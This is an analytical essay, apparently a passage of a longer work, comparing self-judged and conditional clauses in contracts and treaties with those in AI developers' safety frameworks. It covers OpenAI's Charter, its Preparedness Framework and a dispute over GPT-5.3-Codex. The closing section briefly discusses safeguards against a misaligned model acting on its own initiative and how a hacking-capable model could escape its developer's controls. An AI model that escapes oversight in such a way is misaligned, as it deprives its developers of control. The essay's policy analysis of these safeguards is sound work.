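In September 2019 a subsidiary of the Chinese insurer Anbang agreed to sell 15 American luxury hotels to MAPS, a company in South Korea's Mirae group, for $5.8 billion. The pandemic arrived before the sale closed, and MAPS claimed a material adverse change. The pandemic had clearly hurt the hotels' business, but the contract made an exception for "natural disasters and calamities". Laster held that a pandemic was a calamity, as Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Court of Chancery Permits Buyer to Terminate Merger* explains,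 so MAPS could not use the vague material adverse change condition to get out of the sale.

MAPS got out because the seller broke a more specific promise in the same contract to run the hotels in the ordinary course of business, "consistent with past practice in all material respects". Mondaq's *Ordinary Course of Business in the Shadow of the Pandemic* reports that the seller closed two hotels and severely limited services at the others. The standard was how the hotels had been run in the past, not how other hotels were run in a pandemic, so it didn't matter that any sensible owner might have done the same. The Delaware Supreme Court agreed in 2021 that the standard was the business's "operational history", according to Hogan Lovells' *AB Stable v. MAPS Hotels*.

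The seller could have asked MAPS for permission to depart from past practice, and MAPS was not allowed to refuse unreasonably. But the seller made the changes first and asked afterwards. Akorn had promised only "commercially reasonable efforts" to operate normally, which leaves more room to respond to an emergency.

The specific promise bound the seller because a judge could compare what the hotels did in March 2020 with what they had done before. It applied whether or not the seller had behaved badly, which is the usual drawback of a condition that outsiders can check. Anthropic's three-month testing deadline, which the company missed by three days without causing harm, worked the same way.

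### Supreme interests

Some arms control treaties let each party decide for itself whether the condition for withdrawal has been met. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defenses against long-range missiles. Both treaties let a party withdraw if it "decides that extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject matter have jeopardized its supreme interests.

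The position of "decides" matters a great deal. Write J(X) for "the party itself judges that X is true". The condition for withdrawal is then

J(extraordinary events ∧ related to the subject matter ∧ supreme interests jeopardized)

All three requirements fall inside J, so the withdrawing state decides whether each is met. For everyone else they amount to a single condition, that the state has decided, even though three requirements joined by "and" should make an exit hard to use. The only requirements outside J are procedural. The state must describe the events in writing and give notice, three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and six under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Notice under the Non-Proliferation Treaty goes to the UN Security Council as well as to the other parties.

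North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It cited military exercises by the United States and South Korea, and demands by international inspectors to see two undeclared sites. The United States, Britain and Russia, the treaty's official custodians, questioned whether these were extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject matter. They could not block the withdrawal, but the notice period left three months to negotiate, and North Korea suspended its notice one day before it was due to take effect.

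In January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day. It argued that it had served all but one day of the notice period in 1993, before suspending its withdrawal. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The treaty has no rule about suspended notices, and its members have never agreed on whether North Korea left lawfully. The notice period helped to delay the exit by almost a decade, but failed in the end because of this gap.

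The United States used the exit clause of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in December 2001. It cited the danger that states and terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction might attack with long-range missiles. Russia called the decision a mistake but had no means of contesting it. The treaty ended six months later, on June 13, 2002. Two days later, work began in Alaska on missile silos that the treaty would have prohibited. The timing suggests that the notice period restrained the United States, though only until it ran out.

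A condition like this also doesn't oblige anybody to leave. Before signing in 1972, the American negotiator stated that if the two countries failed to reach a fuller agreement on offensive weapons within five years, American supreme interests could be jeopardized, and that this would be a basis for withdrawal. The two countries reached no such agreement in that time, but the United States stayed in the treaty for another 25 years.

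### "Which it considers necessary"

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main treaty on trade in goods, has a security exception in which the verb of judgement, "considers", applies to fewer of the conditions. A state may take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, provided that the action concerns nuclear materials, concerns military supplies, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

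Before 2019, according to the case note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, no panel of the World Trade Organization (WTO) had decided whether "which it considers" applies only to "necessary", or also to the interests, or to the emergency as well. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan or forcing them to detour through Belarus. Russia invoked the exception and argued that only Russia could judge whether the exception applied.

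The panel's report, the WTO's *Russia* (2019), rejects that argument. The grammar allowed it, the panel conceded, but the three descriptions exist to limit a state's discretion, and they would limit nothing if the state also decided whether they were met. A state's trade obligations would then depend on "a mere expression of the unilateral will" of that state. The panel divided the exception as follows:

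| Question | Who decides | The answer in Russia's case |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a war or other emergency? | The panel | Yes, since 2014; the UN General Assembly had recognized an armed conflict by December 2016 |
| Did the state act during it? | The panel | Yes, in 2014 and 2016 |
| What were its essential security interests? | The state, in good faith | Russia's vague account was "minimally satisfactory" |
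| Could the action plausibly protect them? | The panel, with a low bar | Yes, since the restrictions concerned traffic near an insecure border |
| Was the action necessary? | The state | The panel did not review this |

In the notation used for the arms treaties, the panel moved the emergency and its timing outside J and left necessity inside. It placed the interests at stake in between. The further an emergency is from armed conflict, the more precisely the state must explain what those interests are.

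Russia won even though it had barely explained itself, at one point presenting its reasons as a "hypothetical question" about unrest in a neighboring country. Ukraine argued that the 2016 restrictions were retaliation for its trade agreement with the European Union. The panel accepted that Russia had responded directly to that agreement, but could not separate the agreement from the wider conflict. A state with mixed motives can therefore pass the plausibility test. Unlike Laster, the panel had no internal messages or witnesses to help it weigh one motive against another.

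The United States, which was not a party to the dispute, told the panel that the matter was "non-justiciable", meaning that no tribunal could rule on it. Its own delegates had taken a different view when they drafted the clause in 1947. Some wanted each country to judge every part of the exception for itself. Others replied that countries would then abuse it to escape the whole agreement, and won the vote. When the countries discussed the clause later that month, the Dutch delegate feared that it was a big loophole that might, for example, let a country protect its farmers by citing the unsigned peace treaties of the Second World War as an emergency. An American delegate replied that the drafters had seen the danger and had tried to limit the clause to real security interests, because an exception for any measure relating to security would "permit anything under the sun".

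Later panels followed the same approach, and states began to lose. In 2020 a panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency and that stopping a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers could plausibly protect Saudi security. But it found no plausible connection between Saudi security and the failure to prosecute a pirate channel that copied the broadcaster's programs. In December 2022, panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminum because a worldwide glut of metal was not comparable to a war. Another panel rejected the United States' claim that security justified its rule on labeling goods from Hong Kong.

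The United States answered that it would not let the WTO decide what its security required, and kept the tariffs. It appealed the rulings to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States was blocking appointments. The appeals left the rulings without legal force, an option Tyson did not have in the Court of Chancery.

### Room for the unforeseen

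One argument for these clauses is that nobody can list every emergency in advance. The American delegate in 1947 cited the years 1939 to 1941, when the United States was not at war but had to control its imports and exports because of the war in Europe. An exception limited to wartime would not have covered this. Similarly, a buyer listing the threats to a hotel business in September 2019 would probably have left out a pandemic. Exits also persuade parties to join. The WTO panel said states had considered the flexibility of escape clauses necessary for the agreements to win the widest possible acceptance, and a treaty that nobody could leave might have had far fewer members.

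What an emergency requires depends on facts nobody could have known beforehand, which is a strong argument for letting a party decide how to respond. The argument is weaker for letting the party decide whether there is an emergency, because the event has already happened by the time anyone invokes the clause, and an outsider can examine it.

A duty to give reasons can have some effect even when the decision belongs wholly to one party. In 2008 the International Court of Justice ruled on France's refusal to send Djibouti the file on the death of a French judge. Their treaty allowed a state to refuse legal help if it considered that helping would harm its security or other essential interests. The court held that France had to use this discretion in good faith, and accepted that its grounds fell within the exception. But the treaty also required reasons for any refusal, and the court found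 that France had breached this duty by giving none. It ordered no remedy beyond that finding, and Djibouti did not get the file.

Most judgement clauses in AI frameworks resemble those in the arms treaties, with every condition inside J, but they have fewer procedural limits. xAI owes nobody advance notice when it reaches its "overall judgment" that a risk is acceptable, and neither does Google DeepMind when it judges its security adequate by means other than the recommended level. The nearest equivalents to the statement of reasons a treaty requires are Google DeepMind's safety case and the public admission of risk that Anthropic's 2024 release clause required.

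A developer could split such a clause the way the WTO panel split the security exception. An outside reviewer would establish whether a rival had released a comparable model with weaker safeguards, and the developer would decide whether it needed to loosen its own safeguards. The reviewer would need the kind of access that Fresenius had to Akorn, and would have to work quickly. Laster ruled a little over five months after Fresenius withdrew, a pace his court considered highly expedited. The WTO panel's report came out more than two and a half years after Ukraine's complaint, and Russia's restrictions were in force throughout.

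## Treaties whose duties depend on what other states do

A state that leaves a treaty to protect its supreme interests is judging its own situation. Many treaties also have conditions about other states, such as whether they ratify, how far they cut emissions or what warships they build. Such a condition can bring a duty into force or loosen one that already applies. AI developers use both kinds: they promise stronger safeguards if rivals adopt them, and they keep the right to lower their own if a rival does less.

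### Forty-four ratifications

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, forbids its parties to set off any nuclear explosion. The treaty takes effect 180 days after all 44 states on an attached list have ratified it. By July 2026, 179 states had ratified it, according to *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026), an announcement from the CTBTO, the organization preparing to run the treaty. Only 35 of them are on the list, so the treaty is still not in force.

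The trigger joins 44 conditions with "and":

(state 1 ratifies ∧ state 2 ratifies ∧ … ∧ state 44 ratifies) → the ban takes effect

Every state on the list therefore has a veto, however many other countries ratify. Even if each one independently had a 98 percent chance of ratifying, the chance of all 44 ratifying would be 0.98⁴⁴, or about 41 percent.

The test ban treaty is missing nine required ratifications. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel, which have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have done neither. The ninth is Russia, which ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023 to "mirror" the American position, as the Arms Control Association notes.

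Nine required ratifications were also missing at the end of 2008, when the treaty had 148 in total, according to Patricia Lewis's foreword to Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009), a history of the negotiations. The number missing fell to eight when Indonesia ratified in 2012 and returned to nine when Russia withdrew its ratification. The treaty is therefore no closer to taking effect than it was in 2008, although 31 more countries have ratified it since then.

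Negotiators knew that the 44-state rule could endanger the treaty. Critics raised this objection in the summer of 1996, according to IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), a history by a doctors' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons. But several nuclear powers did not want to give up testing while others remained free to continue. The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties* recounts that the United States would have accepted the five recognized nuclear-weapon states plus a set number of others. China insisted on India, Israel and Pakistan as well, Russia would not join without China, and Britain also insisted on the formula that was adopted. Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* explains that the list consists of states that had research or power reactors at the time. That criterion covered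 India, Israel and Pakistan without singling them out.

India's ambassador answered that her country would sign "not now, not ever" while the clause remained, because a treaty should not depend on the signature of a state that objects to it. India then blocked the consensus that the negotiating conference in Geneva needed, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The clause was meant to get India to join, but it gave India a public reason to refuse. India may well have refused anyway, and it tested nuclear weapons two years later.

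A looser rule might not have helped much. Under the formula that the United States preferred, the ban would still not be in force, because only two of the five nuclear-weapon states, Britain and France, have ratified it and not withdrawn their ratification. A rule that counted any 60 ratifications would have brought the ban into force long ago, but most of the countries bound by it would have had no nuclear weapons to test.

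The ratifying states hold regular conferences on how to bring the treaty into force. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records the fourteenth. These conferences can press the states whose ratification is still needed, but can't waive the requirement. One conference issued a declaration, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, regretting "the absence for many years of any further progress". The willing states could also agree to apply the treaty provisionally among themselves, which Johnson regards as a last resort.

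### What runs without the treaty

Much of the treaty's monitoring system operates even though the treaty is not in force. The signatories set up a preparatory commission in November 1996, and it has built a worldwide network that monitors the ground, oceans and air for explosions and samples the air for radioactive material. By July 2026, the commission had certified 307 of a planned 337 facilities. In 2006, when about 60 percent of the network was in place, 20 stations detected a small North Korean nuclear test.

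Testing has also nearly stopped. Countries have set off more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. Since the treaty opened for signature, the only states known to have tested are the three on the list that never signed it: India and Pakistan, in 1998, and North Korea, between 2006 and 2017.

The pattern suggests that signing matters even before the ban is in force, when signatories already have a legal duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. But the United States began its voluntary moratorium in 1992, four years before it signed, so its signature can't explain why it stopped testing. China is a better example because it tested 45 times between 1964 and 1996 and then, as far as anyone has shown, stopped in the year of the treaty.

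This restraint is now in doubt. In October 2025 President Trump announced in a post, reproduced by the Hoover Institution, that "because of other countries' testing programs" he had ordered American tests "on an equal basis". In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, the State Department official responsible for arms control, said that an equal basis "presumes a response to a prior standard" and pointed to China and Russia, according to SpaceWar. American restraint has thus become a conditional commitment not to test unless others do, and the United States judges for itself whether they have.

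The United States accuses China of setting off a secret nuclear explosion on June 22, 2020, which China denies (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). The monitoring network recorded two tiny seismic events that day, twelve seconds apart. But it can reliably detect only explosions equivalent to about 500 tons of TNT or more, and these events were far smaller, so its data can't show what caused them. A Norwegian seismology foundation also found a signal but could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

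The treaty provides for on-site inspections that might settle such a dispute, but only once it is in force, which requires all 44 states to ratify it. By not ratifying, the United States and China are both helping to block the inspections that could check the American accusation. Inspections would also become available only when the states had least reason to suspect one another of staying out in order to conduct nuclear tests.

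The Trump administration has declared that it will not seek the Senate's consent to ratify the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*. In August 2026 Yeaw again argued that the suspected Chinese tests justified preparing to resume American tests, as Salem (2026) reported in *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*. On September 30 the United States set off an underground explosion in Nevada, but NNSA (2026), the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, said it was a chemical explosion meant to improve detection of small nuclear tests.

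### Counting emissions instead of names

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialized countries to limit their greenhouse gas emissions and cut them overall by about 5 percent from 1990 levels by 2008–2012. It would take effect 90 days after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialized countries that together had produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. No specific country had to ratify. A UN official could check both conditions using a list of ratifications and a published table of emissions.

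At first, no country could block the protocol alone, because even the largest emitter, the United States, had only 36.1 percent. But in 2001 President George W. Bush rejected the protocol. The remaining countries had 63.9 percent, only 8.9 points above the required 55, so any country with a share larger than 8.9 percent could now block it alone. Japan's 8.5 percent was slightly too small, but Russia's 17.4 percent was enough.

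The margin shrank further in June 2002, when Australia, with 2.1 percent, announced that it would not ratify, leaving 6.8 points to spare. Japan could then have blocked the protocol, but it had ratified the same month. Each refusal gives the countries that are still undecided more power to block the protocol, even though emissions and the text stay the same.

Russia was slow to ratify. Its emissions had collapsed along with Soviet industry, so it could meet its target without cuts and expected to sell spare allowances. The other countries had already nearly doubled the credit it could claim for its forests. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin promised to speed up ratification. Russia ratified that November, which raised the total from 44.2 to 61.6 percent, and the protocol took effect in February 2005.

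The Paris Agreement of 2015 has a similar double threshold, but it is 55 countries and 55 percent of the whole world's greenhouse gas emissions. In the official table, China had 20.1 percent, the United States 17.9 and Russia 7.5. Countries other than China and the United States had 62 percent between them, so they could have met the emissions threshold on their own.

| | Who must ratify | Who could block it at the outset | Time from adoption to taking effect |
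|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban | 44 named states | Any one of the 44 | Not in force after 30 years |
| Kyoto | 55 countries, with 55% of industrialized countries' 1990 carbon dioxide | The United States and Russia together, but not the United States and Japan | 7 years and 2 months |
| Paris | 55 countries, with 55% of world greenhouse gases | China, the United States and Russia together | Under 11 months |

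The larger denominator explains only part of the difference. Under Paris each country chooses its own target, so ratifying it committed governments to much less than ratifying Kyoto did. The American president could also join Paris without a Senate vote. In 1997 the Senate had resolved, by 95 votes to 0, that the United States should not sign a climate treaty binding industrialized countries unless it also bound developing ones, which Kyoto did not do. In September 2016 the United States and China joined Paris on the same day, and other governments hurried to bring the agreement into force before the November US election.

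A threshold can also be met too late to matter. The Kyoto Protocol's second round of targets, for 2013 to 2020, needed acceptance by 144 parties, three quarters of the total. The 144th accepted in October 2020, and the amendment took effect on December 31, the last day of the period it covered.

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty that has entered into force usually doesn't lapse merely because its membership later falls below the number needed to start it. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, and the agreement has remained in force for everyone else. Russia's withdrawal of its ratification mattered more to the test ban treaty, because that treaty had not yet entered into force and losing a ratification moved it further from doing so.

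### Thirty percent if others did enough

In March 2007 the European Union's leaders promised to cut emissions by at least 20 percent from 1990 levels by 2020, whatever anybody else did. They would raise this to 30 percent as part of a global agreement, provided that other developed countries committed themselves to "comparable" reductions and that the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately:

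(global agreement ∧ comparable cuts by developed countries ∧ adequate contributions by advanced developing countries) → 30 percent

The EU itself decided whether others had done enough. In 2009 the European Commission proposed comparing countries' efforts by income per person, emissions per unit of output, past emissions and population growth, but other governments had not agreed to this method. The choice of measure, including the base year, made a great difference. At the Copenhagen climate conference that December, the United States offered to cut emissions 17 percent from their 2005 level. The EU's 30 percent cut from 1990 was equivalent to about 25 percent from 2005, so by that measure the American offer was about two thirds the size of the European one. Measured from 1990, the American cut was only about 4 percent, compared with the EU's 30 percent.

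Copenhagen produced no binding global agreement, and a Commission paper in May 2010 concluded that the conditions for the 30 percent offer had not been met. The paper also showed that the recession had made cuts cheaper. Reaching 30 percent would cost about €81 billion a year by 2020, only €11 billion more than leaders had expected to pay for 20 percent. Ministers from Britain, France and Germany argued for going ahead anyway, since nothing in the offer stopped the EU from doing more on its own. Poland, which relies heavily on coal, resisted, and the EU never adopted the higher target.

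EU emissions in 2020 were more than 30 percent below the 1990 level, partly because of the pandemic. The EU therefore reached the target it had made conditional on other countries' efforts, without ever declaring the condition met. Crediting the conditional promise with that cut would be a mistake.

The offer probably gave other countries too little reason to change their plans. The extra 10 points amounted to a little over 1 percent of world emissions. Several of those countries had also made conditional offers. Japan promised a 25 percent cut if all major economies joined a fair and effective agreement, and Australia offered between 5 and 25 percent, depending on what other countries agreed to do. Two countries that each promise "I will if you will" can both do nothing without breaking their promises.

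### Matching the offers

A rule that combines such offers can avoid this deadlock. Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for Public Good Provision in Dynamic Settings*, designed one and tested it in a laboratory. Each player names a number *k*, which means "I will contribute if at least *k* of us contribute in total". The rule then selects the largest set of players whose conditions all hold, and only they contribute.

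Suppose there are five players, contributing costs 10, and each contribution is worth 4 to every player. A player who contributes alone loses 6, so without a rule of this sort everyone has a reason to hold back. If all five contribute, each gains 5 × 4 − 10 = 10. The outcome depends on what the players demand of one another:

| Numbers named | Who contributes | Gains |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | All five | 10 each |
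| 3, 3, 3, 3, and one refusal | Four | 6 for each contributor, 16 for the refuser |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | All five | 10 each |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, and one refusal | Nobody | 0 for everyone |

A player does better by refusing and letting the others contribute if they will settle for three participants. If they insist on all five, refusing means giving up a gain of 10, so the player has good reason to join. This is the best argument for a clause like the test ban's, which stops any listed state from benefiting from the others' restraint while it continues testing. But the threat of losing the deal works only on a player who wants it. A state that prefers to remain free to test loses nothing by refusing, and its refusal blocks the agreement for everyone else.

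In the experiment, participants could change their numbers each round. The theory predicts that groups will settle on outcomes where no player can be made better off without making another worse off, though some players may contribute nothing. Groups using the rule contributed more than groups whose members simply chose whether to contribute.

Conditional commitments were easier to carry out in the laboratory than they would be for governments and AI companies. Each participant either contributed or didn't, and a computer counted the offers and collected from everyone whose condition was met. With a treaty, someone has to measure cuts before judging whether they are "comparable", and a government can still back out afterwards. The experiment does suggest that some of the trouble with conditional offers arises because each party waits for the others, and that a neutral body could fix this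 by collecting the offers and announcing which ones can all be met together.

### Bigger guns

Between the world wars, the leading naval powers used conditions of the opposite kind, which loosened limits when another country built too much. In the London Naval Treaty of 1930, Britain, the United States and Japan accepted ceilings on their cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy did not. Under an "escalator clause", any of the three could exceed its ceiling if it judged that new construction by an outside power materially affected its security. It first had to tell the other two how large the increase would be and why it was needed. They could then make proportionate increases in the same type of ship, so a party would have gained little by using the clause on a pretext. Britain invoked the clause in 1936 to keep old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap.

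Japan walked out of the talks on a successor treaty, which Britain, the United States and France signed in March 1936. It limited battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to a caliber of 14 inches. But the gun limit would rise to 16 inches if any of the five powers that had signed the Washington naval treaty of 1922 failed to accept it by April 1, 1937. The condition was disjunctive, since any one refusal would meet it, and checking it required no judgment. Japan refused, and the limit rose on April 1.

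The United States used the change to switch its new North Carolina class from 14-inch to 16-inch guns in 1937. It had designed the turrets so that they could be adapted for larger guns. Britain was also free to use bigger guns, but it had already ordered 14-inch guns for its King George V class under the stricter limit, and it kept them to avoid delay.

### Japan's hidden battleships

The limit on tonnage had a more complicated clause. A party could exceed it if a country outside the treaty authorized, built or acquired an oversized ship, and if the party considered a departure necessary for its own security. It then had to notify the others, consult them about keeping the increase small, and wait three months:

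(an outsider's ship breaks the limits ∧ J(departure is necessary)) → the party may exceed the limits

Here the party's own judgement (J) applies only to its response, not to whether the fact that prompts the response exists. The WTO panel later read the security exception in much the same way.

The factual half was fairly easy to check because a battleship took about four years to build, only a small number of very large shipyards could build one, and the parties to the 1936 treaty had to tell one another a new ship's size and armament months before laying the keel. But outsiders could count ships much more easily than they could estimate their tonnage. Germany and Italy each declared battleships, including the *Bismarck*, at 35,000 tons when they exceeded 40,000.

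Japan owed the others no information once it had left the talks, and it hid its ships altogether. It began building the *Yamato* in November 1937 in a covered dock at Kure, and later hung rope screens around the *Yamato*'s sister ship at Nagasaki. The other navies heard rumors of very large battleships but had no proof. On February 5, 1938, Britain, the United States and France asked Japan to assure them by February 20 that it was not building ships above the limit. They wrote that without an assurance they would have to assume it was, but Japan declined to give one.

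The treaty let the three governments exceed the limit only if an oversized ship existed or had been authorized, and they could not show this. They therefore lowered the standard of proof from "if we know that Japan is exceeding the limit" to "unless Japan rules it out". It was reasonable to draw this inference from Japan's silence, because Japan had been pressed to answer and could easily have done so. It would be far riskier for an AI developer to treat a rival's silence as proof of weak safeguards. Companies routinely keep most of their work secret, and a training run has no visible sign comparable to a shipyard, so a developer that reasoned this way could release itself from its promises nearly whenever it liked.

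Britain and the United States invoked the clause on March 31, and on June 30 the three parties raised the limit to 45,000 tons. The United States designed its Iowa class to the full 45,000 tons, while Britain said it would stay at 40,000 for the time being, and France said it would stay at 35,000 as long as no other power in continental Europe went higher. All three had underestimated the *Yamato*, which displaced about 64,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns, while the treaty limit on guns stayed at 16 inches.

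## OpenAI's clauses about rival developers

The naval treaties freed a country from its limits if another country built too much. OpenAI reserved a similar freedom in 2025 in case a rival was careless. In 2018, by contrast, it had promised to stop competing with a rival that was careful.

### Yielding to a careful rival

The earlier promise is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The company feared that the last stretch before AGI would become a race with no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project":

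(rival is value-aligned ∧ rival is safety-conscious ∧ rival is close to AGI ∧ rival is ahead) → stop competing and assist

A single rival is enough to meet this trigger, but it must satisfy all four conditions itself. A careful rival that is behind doesn't meet it, even if a reckless one is ahead. The conditions are also in tension, because taking precautions can make a project lose its lead.

Closeness to AGI is the only condition with anything like a measure. OpenAI wrote that a typical trigger "might be" a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years. That chance has to be estimated, and two honest forecasters with the same facts might put it at 30 and 70 percent. The threshold is also fairly low. A project with a 30 percent chance of success in each of the two years would meet it, since 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, but would still fail almost half the time. OpenAI would therefore have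 to step aside while the outcome was in doubt, which is also when its help would be most useful.

The Charter doesn't define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious", and it names nobody to decide whether a rival meets either description. OpenAI would work out the specifics in "case-by-case agreements", and the trigger seems to be one of those specifics. If so, there is no definite trigger until OpenAI and the rival agree on one, and either can refuse.

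The words "before we do" are also ambiguous. They might mean that the rival gets close to AGI while OpenAI is still far from it. OpenAI could then avoid the duty by keeping up with its rivals, so a promise meant to prevent a race would encourage one. Or they might mean that the rival is close and OpenAI hasn't yet built AGI, even if OpenAI is just as close. Two careful companies that had both made this promise would then each have to stop and assist the other, so in practice they would work together.

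OpenAI has used the clause to reassure people, listing it in the 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* among the arrangements meant to align its incentives with a good outcome. But the principles it published in April 2026 no longer include the promise (Euronews, 2026). index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* calls the new approach to competition a 180-degree shift. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, with no note that it had been replaced, so it is unclear whether the promise still stands.

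feedbagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* summarizes an article arguing that OpenAI should now keep its promise and surrender the race to Anthropic, because Anthropic's culture and technical approach make it the kind of project the Charter describes. Culture and technical approach bear only on the first two conditions. The argument also needs Anthropic to be close to AGI and ahead of OpenAI, and OpenAI could dispute all four conditions. OpenAI left the promise out of its new principles, which suggests it would probably reject the argument.

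### Loosening for a careless one

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Unlike Meta's old "uniquely enable" test, the biological threshold can't become harder to reach because of a rival's progress, since OpenAI compares the help a model gives an amateur with what the tools available in 2021 offered.

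A rival's conduct can, however, lower the safeguards that OpenAI requires. If another developer has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of this version, lists four checks on that power:

| Check | What an outsider can verify |
|---|---|
| OpenAI rigorously confirms that the risk has changed | A good deal if the rival has released its system, very little if it hasn't |
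| OpenAI publicly acknowledges the adjustment | That OpenAI made an announcement, but not that it changed nothing without one |
| OpenAI assesses that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk | Only the reasoning that OpenAI chooses to publish |
| OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than the rival's | Part of it, since OpenAI promises supporting information but the rival doesn't |

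For the first check, it is enough under the framework for a rival to "develop or release" a high-risk system, while the announcement mentions only a rival that "releases" one. OpenAI could therefore rely on a system that outsiders have never seen. The demand for rigorous confirmation limits this somewhat, because suspicion of a secretive rival, which was enough for the three navies in 1938, would not be enough here.

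OpenAI argues for the clause on the grounds that a careless rival could raise the risk to the world so much that OpenAI's own safeguards would no longer reduce it by much. The usual objection is that measuring risk against competitors lets standards slide across the industry, and Stelling and colleagues raised it about several companies. OpenAI acknowledges this danger and says the fourth check is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

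That check prevents two companies with the same clause from lowering their safeguards step by step in response to each other, as two companies that merely match each other can. Suppose safeguards have a strength from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a rival at 3. OpenAI could drop to 4. If the rival had the same clause, it couldn't use OpenAI's drop to justify one of its own, because it would have to stay above OpenAI and is already below. Anthropic's 2024 release clause had no such floor. OpenAI's floor, however, is only as high as the careless rival's safeguards. If another company without the clause were at 1, OpenAI could drop to 2, provided it judged that overall risk wouldn't meaningfully rise.

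A less noticeable passage allows a similar comparison without the four checks. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own leaders, judges whether the safeguards for a launch are sufficient. It must consider, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. A rival's carelessness could thus count in favor of a launch in an ordinary review, and OpenAI might never have to announce that it had lowered its requirements.

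The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee appoints its members, makes the final decision and can act without the group, though the company's board can reverse the decision. OpenAI did not invoke the competitor clause in its two August 2026 statements on the Astra model, when it was taking on the considerable burden of tightening its safeguards.

### One finding, two advantages

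Set side by side, the two clauses look like this:

(rival is careful ∧ rival is ahead) → OpenAI must yield

(rival is careless ∧ rival has a dangerous model) → OpenAI may loosen its safeguards

The two clauses are compatible, and both could apply at once if one rival were careful and another careless. But both depend on OpenAI's judgement of how careful its competitors are. Judging a rival careless would suit a company that wanted neither to step aside nor to spend more on safeguards, because it removes the duty to yield under one clause and helps to establish the right to loosen safeguards under the other.

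OpenAI also wrote the duty in less detail than the permission. It did not specify who decides whether the duty applies or by what procedure, and it only suggested a measure, so it can ignore the duty without clearly breaking it. The permission has four checks, which make it harder to use. For a company that takes its text seriously, the permission is the better drafted clause.

### "In conjunction with"

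A dispute in February 2026 was about whether another of OpenAI's conditions contained an "and". OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI said in the model's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold but was activating the associated safeguards.

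The framework's safeguards for this threshold include protection against a misaligned model, one that might cause severe harm on its own initiative. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without that protection. As Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the company replied that it needed the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods.

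Let C be high cyber capability, L long-range autonomy and S the safeguards against misalignment. The two readings are

Midas Project: C → S

OpenAI: (C ∧ L) → S

OpenAI believed that L was false, so on its own reading it had no obligation. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

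The wording is in a table with one column for risks and another for safeguards. The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" is in the risk column, where it helps explain how a model good at hacking could escape OpenAI's controls. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment and doesn't mention autonomy. This favors the Midas Project's reading, although OpenAI's isn't absurd, since a safeguard presumably exists to counter the risk listed beside it. The safeguards column also specifies that the protection is required for "large-scale internal deployment", so even the Midas Project's reading should include a second condition about how widely OpenAI uses the model in-house.

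A model's lack of autonomy would help OpenAI under either reading, because an appendix to the framework accepts it as one way to show that the risk from misalignment is low enough. The readings differ when nobody knows how autonomous the model is. Under C → S, OpenAI still has to make the case that the model is safe, and the uncertainty makes that harder. Under (C ∧ L) → S, it doesn't have to make that case until somebody has found L to be true.

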